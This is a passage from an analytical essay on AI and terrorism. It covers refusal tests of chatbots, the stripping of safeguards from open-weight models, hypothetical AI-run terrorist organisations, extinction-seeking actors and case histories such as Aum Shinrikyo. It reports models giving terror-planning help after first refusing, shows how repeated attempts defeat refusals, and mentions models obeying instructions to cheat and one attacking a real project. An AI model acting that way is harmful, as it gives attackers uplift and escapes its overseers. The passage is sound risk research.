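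Such a case involves no human recruiter, but it is still very different from the kind of organisation LoPucki describes, because the chatbot has no plan and the person decides whether to attack and bears all the risk. In the cases described here, people chose the targets and carried out the attacks or prepared to do so. No known terrorist attack or plot has involved an AI agent acting without human direction.

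Researchers disagree about how much AI will change terrorism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian (2026) expect AI to reinforce existing trends more than it creates new forms of terrorism. Guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade. The historical part of their argument, as summarised in HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, is that terrorist groups are short of money, so they adopt technology selectively and prefer cheap, reliable methods.

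Byman and Subrahmanian's CSIS brief came out on the same day in July 2026 as Juelich's study, which found that Boko Haram had adopted AI quickly and systematically. The brief and the study conflict less than they seem to, because chatbots are cheap enough for a poor group to adopt quickly, and Boko Haram used them to improve the gun and bomb attacks it was already carrying out. The brief's argument from history is much less useful for judging an organisation run by a program, because no such organisation has a track record.

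### What refusals prevent

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with violence. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, published a test of 27 leading models. The group sent them almost 2,500 requests based on how terrorists have used AI, each as a single message with no follow-up. The models refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then provided the content anyway. Around a third of all responses contained usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. ICCT reports this last figure as a third of the models, but it counts responses.

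A larger test in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, even though some requests began by stating that the writer was a terrorist. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, so it could fail while refusing nearly every request.

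Government investigators have had similar results. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing (described in IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, 2026). Juelich describes the resulting plans as viable, but nobody tried to carry them out, and terrorists often fail at plans that look sound.

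None of these tests directly measures uplift. That would require comparing what people achieve with and without AI, as some researchers have done in biology. Judging whether a text looks useful is easier, but it probably overstates the danger, because an attacker also needs materials, practice and nerve.

Tests with single messages may also understate it because a team can keep asking. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks once has a 10% chance of getting an answer, while a team that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance. If the model refused 99% of the time, the team's chance would be 18%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused a question will often refuse similar ones and a company may close the account. But the example shows why refusals might stop an impulsive teenager and do little against a trained unit.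 Former Boko Haram members said that their chatbots refused sensitive requests but that trained users got answers anyway. Those models were from 2025 or earlier, and Juelich did not test whether the same people would succeed with the latest ones.

Refusals by AI models could hinder an autonomous organisation more than a human one. When a chatbot refuses to help a human group, the members can consult a book, ask an expert or work the problem out themselves. An autonomous organisation has nobody else to plan a killing if the model that makes all its decisions refuses. A campaign lasting months would also require thousands of decisions, and the model might refuse at any of them, or the model's developer might notice what it was doing.

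This protection depends on how well the model judges what it is being asked to do. Köbis and colleagues found that AI models usually obeyed instructions to cheat that half of the human participants refused. Mythos 5 attacked a real project while its safeguards were off. An agent given one small task at a time might also never see enough of the plan to object to it.

### Models that their makers cannot recall

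People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, as *Guardrails Under Test* explains. The developer can improve the model's refusals, watch for suspicious use and cut off a customer. An open-weight model gives its maker none of this control, because anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and alter it. Tech Against Terrorism points out that people can remove an open model's safety controls with free tools, and that nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating.

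Removing the safety controls from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cut its score on the safety test from 97 out of 100 to about 3, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. In the July test, altered open models complied with almost every request. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) notes that Tech Against Terrorism paid for that test itself. A good score for an open model therefore applies only to the version its maker released.

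Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its answers may be poor even when it has been altered to answer every question. Someone planning a single attack might do better with a stronger closed model that refuses half the time. The altered model's advantage is that it will not refuse requests or report anyone, and it remains available if a company closes an account.

Those qualities would matter more to an initiator than to a bomber with a few questions. An organisation built on a closed model would end when the developer found it and cut it off, which makes the developer something like a human controller, even if it does not know that the organisation exists. An organisation built on an altered open-weight model would avoid this risk, but it would have to use a less capable model and pay for its own computers. A weaker model would have the most trouble with the tasks that agents have found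 hardest, such as earning a steady income and passing as a legitimate customer.

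## Whether extinction-seeking terrorism is a serious danger: the two views

Someone who built an organisation on an open-weight model could give it any goal, including human extinction. The seriousness of this danger depends on whether anyone wants that outcome and could come close to achieving it. Several philosophers and AI researchers think that some people would end the world if they could, and that technology is starting to give them the means. Two specialists in terrorism agree that such people exist but think their chances of success are extremely low for now.

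### Who would press a doomsday button

Early writers on human extinction concentrated on dangerous technologies and paid little attention to the people who might use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) illustrates the problem with two imaginary worlds. In one, almost everyone has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but everyone is peaceful. In the other, there is only one such weapon, but the quarter of the population with access to it are all psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous even though it has fewer weapons.

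In a longer 2016 paper, *Agential Risks*, Torres imagines that every person on Earth has a button that would kill everybody. To press it knowingly, someone would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Most violent groups don't meet both conditions. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom, which it could not have achieved by wiping out the Irish. States usually want to survive too. Torres concludes that fewer types of people would want extinction than one might suspect.

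Those who remain include some religious and environmental extremists, people who see extinction as the only way to end suffering, and individuals with private grievances, who Torres thinks could be the most numerous. One example is the pair of teenagers who killed 13 people and then themselves at Columbine High School in 1999. Torres finds it plausible that they would have pressed the button, but this is a guess, since they never had such a weapon. Torres also concedes that no notable group has wanted both to die and to kill everyone.

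Torres expects the danger to grow, partly because climate change and species loss will strain societies, and apocalyptic movements tend to arise in times of extreme stress. Many people already hold beliefs that such movements could build on. In a 2010 survey that Torres cites, 41% of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. But hardly any of them have tried to hasten his return by force, so the number of believers is a poor guide to the number of potential attackers.

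The button also makes the decision much easier than it would be in reality. Pressing it takes a second, so a despairing person might press it before they could change their mind. A real attempt would take months or years of work, with many chances to give up. The test therefore probably overstates how many people would go through with it. Releasing a program that nobody can recall would be more like pressing the button, because whoever released it would have to decide only once.

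### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom treats this as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

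The hypothesis could be true because of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation "even at high cost to themselves". If each person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a population of billions will contain many people who do. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group and cannot be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, hundreds of people acting separately might each destroy a city, and civilisation could collapse without any organised campaign.

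Reducing the number of such people would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how powerful a new weapon would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, and is as likely to lie between one and ten as between 1,000 and 10,000. Then 8,000 potential attackers would be enough in about 98% of cases, and 4,000 would be enough in about 90%. Halving the number of potential attackers would therefore cut the risk by only about 8%. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

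Bostrom concludes that threats of punishment would not protect the world from a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. LoPucki reaches a similar conclusion about programs, but Bostrom is writing about human attackers.

The residual is much broader than the group of people who want human extinction. It includes extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who only want to see what would happen. Bostrom's definition of devastation also covers events far short of extinction. It includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The figure of one in a million is Bostrom's judgement of what is plausible, and nobody has measured it.

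### A story about AI and deliberate killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies futures in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans according to who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. A future that fits several categories goes into the first one on this list that it fits. If one person launched a program to kill everyone, that would therefore count as killing by individuals, even if the program did everything after the launch.

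Their story about individuals begins with realistic simulations of the world, which people use for business and entertainment. Some users compete to commit the worst simulated atrocities, and talk of destroying humanity becomes a common joke. A few people come to want it sincerely, whether to punish humanity for past evils, end its suffering, make way for AI, or feel the greatest possible power over other people. Small groups with AI assistants rehearse an attack in the simulations until they have dealt with everything that might go wrong, and then carry it out.

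Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to prevent and do not claim that it will happen. The rehearsal seems the least convincing step. A simulation would have to predict how governments, doctors and frightened people would respond to an attack unlike any in history, so the plotters could not know whether its predictions were right. The story gives the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as an example of a group that has openly called for extinction. But Torres points out that this movement rejects violence and coercion, so it is weak evidence that anyone would take part in such an attack.

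### Terrorists who want an audience

An older argument holds that terrorists have little reason to kill very large numbers of people. In 1975, Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. In this view, terrorists used violence to get a political result, and a group that killed too many people might lose its supporters and provoke a crackdown. Jenkins revised his view after the attacks of September 11, 2001, writing that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people dead as well as a lot of people watching.

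The revision weakens the argument as a reason to expect small attacks, but less so as a reason to doubt that terrorists would seek extinction. A group that wants thousands dead and millions watching still needs those millions alive. Extinction would leave no human audience, although *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) suggests that an attacker might be addressing God, nature or a future species instead.

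### Three routes to extinction

Kallenborn and Ackerman are sceptical of the danger, but they expect that among roughly eight billion people, a few will almost inevitably come to see killing everyone as a solution. They also find that several groups have shown an interest in causing extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation, but that ambition has "vastly outweighed" capability. To judge whether this could change, they consider three ways terrorists might cause such harm.

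A group could try to kill everyone with its own weapon or by provoking states to use theirs. Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that might plausibly allow terrorists to threaten humanity directly. Even then, a disease would have to overcome the natural limits on epidemics and the world's efforts to contain it. A group could provoke a nuclear war without such a weapon, but only if political leaders reacted as it hoped, probably during an already severe crisis.

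Terrorists could also sabotage something that protects humanity from another danger. If a huge asteroid were approaching, a group that stopped the mission to deflect it could cause extinction without directly killing anyone. This might need no more skill than an ordinary bombing, but it could work only if there were such an asteroid and no time to launch another mission. Disrupting a climate summit would achieve much less, because the leaders could meet again a few weeks later.

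Finally, an attack might make extinction more likely even if nobody intended it. After a large attack, governments might move money from preparing for other catastrophes to counterterrorism. If the attackers used a biological weapon, governments might restrict research that scientists would later need to stop a pandemic. A state might even remove the safeguards from a dangerous AI in its hurry to catch the terrorists.

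Kallenborn and Ackerman compare these routes by how much the attackers must want extinction or collapse, how much capability they need, and how much depends on circumstances they do not control.

| Route | Must the attackers want extinction or collapse? | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | Extraordinary | Lower for a direct attack than for one that relies on states |
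| Sabotage of protective measures | Not always | Often modest | High, because another catastrophe must already be approaching |
| Unintended systemic harm | No | Can be low | High, because another danger must strike while the world is distracted or weakened |

A small group could carry out some of these acts, but the acts would cause extinction only through a rare coincidence. An attack that relied less on coincidence would need far more expertise and money than a typical terrorist group has, even with state support. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore rate the likelihood as "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They give no numerical probability and call their comparison of the routes preliminary. There are also no past successes to study, because a successful attempt would have left no survivors.

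### What has changed since 2023

Kallenborn and Ackerman published their judgement in August 2023, before the AI agents of 2026 existed, but they did mention that AI might lower the barriers considerably. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter version of their paper, they call the routes extremely unlikely at present but warn that this may not last.

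Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that AI could be a "force multiplier" for a small group. He did not think extinction by terrorists was something to "lose sleep over at the moment", and he considered sabotage much more plausible than a direct attack. He said AI able to destroy humanity on its own might be five years away, or 50, or might never arrive. The interview appeared only a month after the paper, so it does not cover later progress either.

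That progress affects the three routes differently. A direct attack has been out of reach mainly because it needs so much expertise, and AI can supply some of that. AI is much less help to a group that wants to sabotage an asteroid mission, because the group would still need an asteroid to appear. The case for revising the 2023 rating therefore rests mostly on direct attacks, which Ackerman then considered the less plausible danger.

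Some recent writing on terrorism supports the sceptics. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' capabilities, although it can make some of their activities more efficient. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that American officials and AI companies have worried so much about engineered plagues and nuclear bombs that they may neglect the more likely danger of AI helping terrorists with ordinary attacks.

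Both are good reasons to expect AI to contribute to more bombings than plagues. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which concerns a technology that may not exist yet and a tiny number of unusual people. If that technology were powerful enough, only one of those people would have to succeed, whatever most terrorists did.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about how many people sincerely want extinction. If one person in a million belonged to Bostrom's residual, and one in a hundred of those wanted everyone dead, there would be 80 such people worldwide. If one in a thousand of them had the skills for a serious attempt, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.08, so there would probably be none. If AI gave those skills to one in ten, there would be eight. These figures are invented, but they show that the danger could grow a hundredfold even if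 no more people wanted extinction.

Actual cases are hard to count because the two sides use different tests. Kallenborn and Ackerman include some groups that wanted civilisation to collapse but expected their own members to survive. Members of these groups would not press Torres's button.

The two sides also differ over whether these people would have to work together. Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that all three routes are currently much harder for an individual than for a group. Family loyalty, romance and thrill-seeking lead some people into ordinary terrorist groups, but these motives would rarely make someone accept the death of everyone. A group would therefore need a shared ideology, and few ideologies support human extinction. In Bostrom's example, where nuclear bombs are easy to make, the attackers don't need to know of each other. Critch and Tsimerman assume small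 groups helped by AI assistants.

How fast dangerous capabilities spread probably matters most. Torres imagines that 500 people in a world of ten billion have a doomsday button, and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in a given decade. The chance that at least one does so in that decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. With only five people, it would be about 5%. These figures would be the same if the 1% were the chance of pressing it on purpose. A technology confined to a few well-guarded institutions would therefore be far less dangerous than one that reached hundreds of unscreened people.

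Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that biotechnology is becoming easier to use, but report that experts disagree about how serious the remaining obstacles are. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help counterterrorism forces as well as terrorists. Bostrom accepts that defences might eventually catch up with some dangerous inventions, but warns that attackers may keep a permanent advantage with others.

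The sceptics seem right about every group that has existed so far. But their rating depends mainly on how much expertise an attack requires, and a judgement from 2023 becomes less reliable as AI supplies more of that expertise.

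## Apocalyptic religious groups

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, trained scientists and followers willing to kill for their leader, which people seeking human extinction have usually lacked. But like most violent apocalyptic groups, Aum expected some of its own members to survive the end of the world. Most people who believe that the world will soon end are content to wait for it rather than try to cause it.

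### From saving the world to starting a war

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 with about fifteen followers. A year later he announced that the god Shiva had chosen him to lead an army of gods and build an ideal society. *In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) traces how his prophecies changed. At first he said that his group, Aum, could prevent a nuclear war by training enough people to reach enlightenment. In 1989, he wrote that Aum might have limited the deaths to a quarter of the world's population, but that it was already too late. In 1990, he promised his followers a nuclear shelter, and by 1994 the group was preparing to fight the outside world.

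Slow recruitment helps to explain the change. Asahara had said that preventing the catastrophe would take 30,000 monks and nuns, but at the end of 1989 he had 390. These figures come from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The researchers interviewed former members, including some on death row.

Their account suggests that Asahara's plans changed well before his sermons did. In 1989, he decided to hasten the end and told a senior follower to prepare to turn the religion into an army. He postponed the plan because a parliamentary election was coming. If Aum won, it could take over Japan without attacking anyone, and if it lost, he would treat the defeat as a divine sign to go ahead with the destruction. Aum ran 25 candidates in the February 1990 election and spent about $7 million on the campaign.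 None won a seat, and Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes.

Within months, Aum made its first attempts at mass murder, which failed so completely that nobody noticed them. At about the same time, around 1,000 people attended a retreat on a remote island. Asahara had told them they would be safe there from a coming disaster, which his inner circle was trying to cause. Anyone who judged Aum by its preaching would have thought it was defensive in 1990 and became aggressive only about four years later.

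In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks the election defeat triggered the decision to start the apocalypse. But if Asahara had already decided in 1989, a better result might only have delayed the violence. Aum had also killed four people before the election: a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who was investigating the group, and the lawyer's wife and baby son.

Asahara justified such killings in a sermon in April 1989, teaching that an enlightened person may kill someone with bad karma to give them a better rebirth. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, told Shainberg, of the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*, that this reasoning could make it an act of compassion to kill everyone in a defiled world. This was the closest Aum's doctrine came to justifying human extinction. Several former members described a vision in which cities burn and collapse while a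 few believers go on meditating in a quiet corner. Lifton (2019) calls such a group a "survivor remnant" in *Losing Reality*. Aum's aim, of the four that Torres distinguishes, was therefore an apocalyptic war, not extinction.

### A dozen people out of tens of thousands

By 1995, Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Operation of the Aum* (1995) put the worldwide total at between 40,000 and 60,000, mostly in Russia. Far fewer had given up their homes to live in its communes. Shimazono put the number at just over 1,100, and Lifton thought it was fewer than 3,000. Three-quarters of the residents on a list the police found were in their twenties or thirties.

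Residents gave the group everything they owned, and new followers could pay thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. The recruits included a doctor, a virologist, a researcher from a steel company and an engineer who had left Japan's space agency after a month. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the murders and attacks themselves, according to Bleek. Many of the others who helped probably did not know what their work was for.

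LoPucki argued that even a bad human collaborator provides some restraint, but Aum's inner circle provided very little. Danzig and colleagues found no open resistance when the leaders moved from ordinary weapons to chemical and biological ones. One member testified that Asahara always sent several people to commit a crime, and that each assumed one of the others would object if it was wrong.

Tomomasa Nakagawa, the group's doctor, became depressed after helping to kill the lawyer's family. Asahara had him locked in a cell for a month. It was barely long enough to lie down in, and videos of Asahara's sermons played there day and night. Nakagawa told the researchers that he came out trusting Asahara more. Another of the killers ran away with $1.5 million of the group's money and then demanded part of it in return for his silence.

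The earlier examples about informers assumed that conspirators decide independently whether to inform, but Asahara had made sure his followers didn't. Each had watched the others commit crimes and had seen what happened to a man who tried to leave.

### The Tokyo attack

In June 1994, Aum released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995, its members released it on several Tokyo subway trains. Published death tolls for the subway attack vary, partly because some victims died long afterwards. Danzig and colleagues give 13 dead and about 6,000 people treated in hospital. A fourteenth victim, who had been bedridden since the attack, died in 2020.

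Lifton told Shainberg that Aum had improvised the subway attack after learning that the police were about to raid its buildings. The group had planned a much larger attack for November, which was supposed to set off the third world war that Asahara had prophesied. Lifton thought the November attack could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. His estimate is a better guide to Aum's ambition than to the danger at the time, because Danzig and colleagues concluded that the group's nerve-gas factory had never reached production.

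If the attack was meant to delay the police, it failed. They raided the group two days later and had arrested about 400 members by October. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

### Why so rich a group fell so far short

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, points out that Aum failed to make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties despite its resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. This was partly because such weapons are difficult to make, but Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered as much.

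Danzig and colleagues report that a few of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it secret but cut the group off from people with the right skills. Other secretive groups would probably face the same dilemma. Asahara's absolute authority got the programmes started quickly but put poor judges of the science in charge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that the leaders often exaggerated their progress to please him.

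Asahara also kept changing his mind. In the Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003), the journalist Shoko Egawa says Asahara wanted things on impulse and didn't think about the consequences. Members visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines, and took an interest in building giant mirrors in space. Egawa thought the group's crimes were so careless that investigators found it hard to believe Aum had committed them, which slowed the police.

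Even a weak police response delayed Aum's weapons work. In the autumn of 1990, officers arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the group was building a weapons plant on the land, but Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not restart the biological programme until 1992, more than a year later. Asahara's goal did not change, which fits LoPucki's distinction between deterring an organisation from a particular means and deterring it from its goal.

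The fear did not last. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites experts who said that official inaction had made Aum feel invincible. After six years of killing, its leaders had good reason to think they could get away with more.

Aum's failures are reassuring only to the extent that another group would repeat them. Danzig and colleagues regard its persistence as a warning, because it continued through accidents and years of failure until it had a weapon that worked. Nakagawa, an insider, believed that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years, but he was not in charge of its chemistry and may have overestimated it. A better-managed group would waste less money than Aum did on projects such as earthquake machines, but it would still have to choose between keeping its plans secret and bringing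 in people who could make them work.

### Other groups that expected the end

The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord was a much smaller American group. It belonged to Christian Identity, a racist movement whose followers, according to Torres, believe they must purify the world through catastrophic violence before Jesus returns. Like Aum, it was active and expected the righteous to survive. It stockpiled weapons at a compound in Arkansas. Federal agents surrounded the compound in April 1985, and the members surrendered after a few days without a battle.

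Heaven's Gate, also American, taught that the world was about to be "recycled" and that its members could escape by leaving their bodies and boarding an alien spacecraft behind a comet. In March 1997, 39 members killed themselves. Nobody stopped them, and no outsiders died. They were trying to save themselves and did nothing to bring about the end of the world, which they left to outside forces.

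Other groups have also turned their violence on their own members. Torres cites the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God in Uganda, which killed 778 people in 2000 after a prophecy failed and its members grew restless. In Kenya, investigators have exhumed more than 400 bodies since 2023 from a forest where, prosecutors say, a preacher told his followers to starve themselves to meet Jesus. They found more graves nearby in 2025. There is no sign that either group was trying to kill all of humanity.

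Islamic State's prophecies were about conquest. Its followers expected to defeat a "Roman" army, meaning the West, near the Syrian town of Dabiq. Part of the victorious army would then take Constantinople, now Istanbul, before Jesus returned and God judged the unbelievers. In August 2016, Torres listed the group among movements that wanted something like the death of everyone. But that December, Torres wrote that weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's aim of Muslim control of the Middle East. The later view seems right, because the prophecies require part of the army to survive and take Constantinople.

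It is less clear how far these prophecies guided the group's decisions. Jessica Stern and J.M. Berger, whom Torres quotes, argue that apocalyptic groups are more willing to commit atrocities because they don't worry about offending supporters. That could explain some of Islamic State's cruelty, but its commanders did not always act as if they believed the prophecy. When Syrian rebels backed by Turkey advanced on Dabiq in October 2016, the group gave up the town with little resistance and said the great battle was still to come. The Sahel branch's raid on the army's drones at Niamey airport in January 2026 had a military purpose that any insurgent group might share. Armies took most of Islamic State's territory in Iraq and Syria, but its branches elsewhere are still fighting.

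### What the hope of survival rules out

Believers who expect to live on a purified Earth have reason to avoid weapons that would make the planet uninhabitable or that they could not protect themselves against. They would also want to be able to stop any AI program they released, because an unstoppable one might kill them too. They could still use weapons that killed huge numbers of people if they had somewhere to hide.

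However, these groups may be wrong about what they can survive. Aum planned nuclear shelters and later tried to show that people who followed its spiritual training had special resistance to chemicals and bacteria. A group that believed this might use a weapon that would kill its own members too, and could cause human extinction while expecting to survive.

The limit does not apply to groups that believe the elect can survive without bodies. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that some believers accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain or pass to a higher existence. An attack that killed everyone would be compatible with that belief. Heaven's Gate held a similar belief about its own members, and Aum believed that killing could improve a victim's rebirth, but neither group combined the two ideas into a plan to kill all of humanity, including themselves.

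### Waiting for the end and trying to cause it

Kallenborn and Ackerman think apocalyptic belief is dangerous only when it is activist, because people who expect God or another outside force to destroy the world are generally content to prepare themselves. Lifton calls Aum's version "apocalyptic activism", meaning its members joined in the violence they thought was needed to bring on the final war.

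Passive apocalyptic belief is extremely common. In a 2012 survey that Torres cites, 83% of respondents in Afghanistan and 68% in Turkey expected the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, to return in their lifetime. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 million people in a country hold such a belief and 300 of them would kill for it. Anyone who treated the belief as a warning sign would be wrong about 99,999 of every 100,000 believers. Even if many more believers would kill, the belief would be almost useless for identifying them.

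Living apart from society is also a weak sign that a group will turn violent. Shimazono cites the Jehovah's Witnesses as a closed but pacifist group, and notes that monasteries are rarely violent. Many of Japan's new religions have revered their leaders and predicted catastrophe without an all-out confrontation with society. In *Globally Aum*, Reader describes Aum as one of the smaller and less successful of these religions, but the one with the greatest effect on security policy around the world. Officials who learned about apocalyptic religion mainly from Aum were relying on a very unusual case.

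Scholars disagree about what made Aum different. Lifton thinks that Asahara was grandiose and paranoid from the start and broke down when outsiders threatened his control. According to a summary of Lifton's *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), the book contains little about how events shaped the group. Shimazono gives more weight to Aum's conflicts with recruits' families, the press and neighbours, and to its organisation. He thinks leader worship becomes truly dangerous only when nobody can check the leader's power. Aum's members had weak ties with each other and lived where Asahara could control them directly. Shimazono also suggests, though he admits this is largely conjecture, that Asahara returned to prophecies of doom in 1992 to revive members' enthusiasm because people were leaving the communes.

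These explanations are compatible, but they were all much easier to see after 1995. Plenty of peaceful groups have a domineering leader and angry neighbours. Mark Juergensmeyer, a scholar of religious violence whom Torres cites, looks instead at how a group understands its situation. People are more likely to see a conflict as a cosmic war if it threatens their identity, if they cannot bear the thought of losing, and if they see no ordinary way to win. Aum came to fit this description after the election, but many groups that have never attacked anyone would fit it too.

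Crimes are a better warning sign than beliefs because investigators can establish them without judging anyone's religion. Bleek argues that Aum's early offences made later ones easier and trapped the people who had committed them. The first came in September 1988, when a follower drowned during a religious exercise and the leaders secretly burned his body because news of his death might have spoiled their application for legal status. Five months later, they strangled his best friend, who had seen him die and wanted to leave the group.

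## Environmental, anti-suffering and nihilist movements that favour extinction

Aum and most other violent religious groups expected some of their own people to survive, but some secular movements want no one to survive. A few environmentalists want humanity to disappear so that other species can recover, and a few people whose main concern is suffering want nobody left to suffer. Nearly everyone in these movements has only wished for extinction or argued for it, without trying to cause it. The few who turned to violence mostly attacked a handful of people or a building.

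### Environmentalists who want fewer humans, or none

The Gaia Liberation Front openly argued for human extinction. In its manifesto, quoted by Kallenborn and Ackerman, the group called humans an "alien species" and a "cancer". It proposed wiping them out with engineered viruses, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline*. The group has no known attacks and may not have been wholly serious, since the manifesto's subtitle, "A Modest Proposal", comes from Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies. In 1989, the *Earth First! Journal*, a radical environmental magazine, printed an "urgent" request for research on a virus that would kill only humans, using a crude joke name for the species.

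The Finnish fisherman and writer Pentti Linkola was plainly serious about wanting a much smaller population living under a strict government, but he did not want extinction. He said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people. He never attacked anyone, and a foundation he started buys old forests to protect them.

Two college students in Chicago, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, started a group called RISE in November 1971. According to a case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013), Schwandner kept a six-page manifesto arguing that the environment could survive only if someone wiped out all but a select few humans. He planned to recruit eight couples to repopulate the planet.

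The two students set out to kill almost everyone in the world with biological weapons, but later narrowed their target to five states around Chicago (Tucker, 1999, *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*). Those states held roughly 1% of humanity. They never carried out an attack. The police arrested them in 1972, and they fled to Cuba. Pera eventually returned and received a light punishment, while Schwandner seems to have died in Cuba.

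RISE came closest to an environmental attempt at extinction, but even it planned for survivors. At least one person talked to the police about it, a common problem for such groups. Such plots are rare. Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* lists only six commonly cited cases of bioterrorism of any kind, and gives only RISE and Aum as examples of groups that wanted mass casualties.

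Individualists Tending to the Wild, which appeared in Mexico in 2011, has hurt more people than RISE did. That August, it sent a parcel bomb that injured two professors at a university campus near Mexico City. In Chile, people acting in its name injured the chairman of the state copper company in 2017 and five people at a Santiago bus stop in 2019. The group started from the ideas of Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, but it gave up his hope of a revolution and came to treat almost anyone as a fair target. It also exaggerates its record. In 2017, it claimed to have killed a student in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of the murder. Its members may well want humans to go extinct, but nothing they have done looks like a plan to cause it.

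### Environmentalists who reject killing

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, shares the Gaia Liberation Front's goal of human extinction but asks people to achieve it by having no more children. This would work only if everyone agreed. If 99.9% of the world's eight billion people stopped having children, eight million would still be free to have them, and the species would continue. The movement can therefore at most shrink the population, unless it stops relying on voluntary action.

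Kaczynski did not want human extinction. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, and he wanted to destroy the technological basis of modern society. He acknowledged that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed itself. He was prepared to accept those deaths, but his goal required survivors who would live in the wild.

James Lee is harder to classify. In September 2010, he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington, armed with a gun and explosives. He demanded programmes that would persuade people to stop having children. After several hours of negotiation, a police sniper killed him. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised every human being. That may be right, but Lee's demand shows that he still hoped to persuade people.

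Radical environmentalists have mostly damaged property rather than hurt people. In 2002, the FBI told Congress that the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front had committed more than 600 criminal acts in the United States since 1996, causing over $43 million in damage. One fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, accounted for about $12 million of this. Neither group had killed anyone in the United States, although arson always risks killing someone by accident. Torres finds it worrying that the largest group of Earth Liberation Front members were well-educated men who were comfortable with technology. But although these members were more skilled than most militants and deeply angry at what humans were doing, they chose to burn buildings rather than try to kill people.

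An environmentalist who sought human extinction would have fewer means to choose from than someone who hated all life, because a nuclear war would kill animals too. An AI program that nobody could stop might also kill them if it used the planet's land and energy for its own goals, so an environmentalist would have a strong reason to keep control of such a program or not to launch it.

### The benevolent world-exploder

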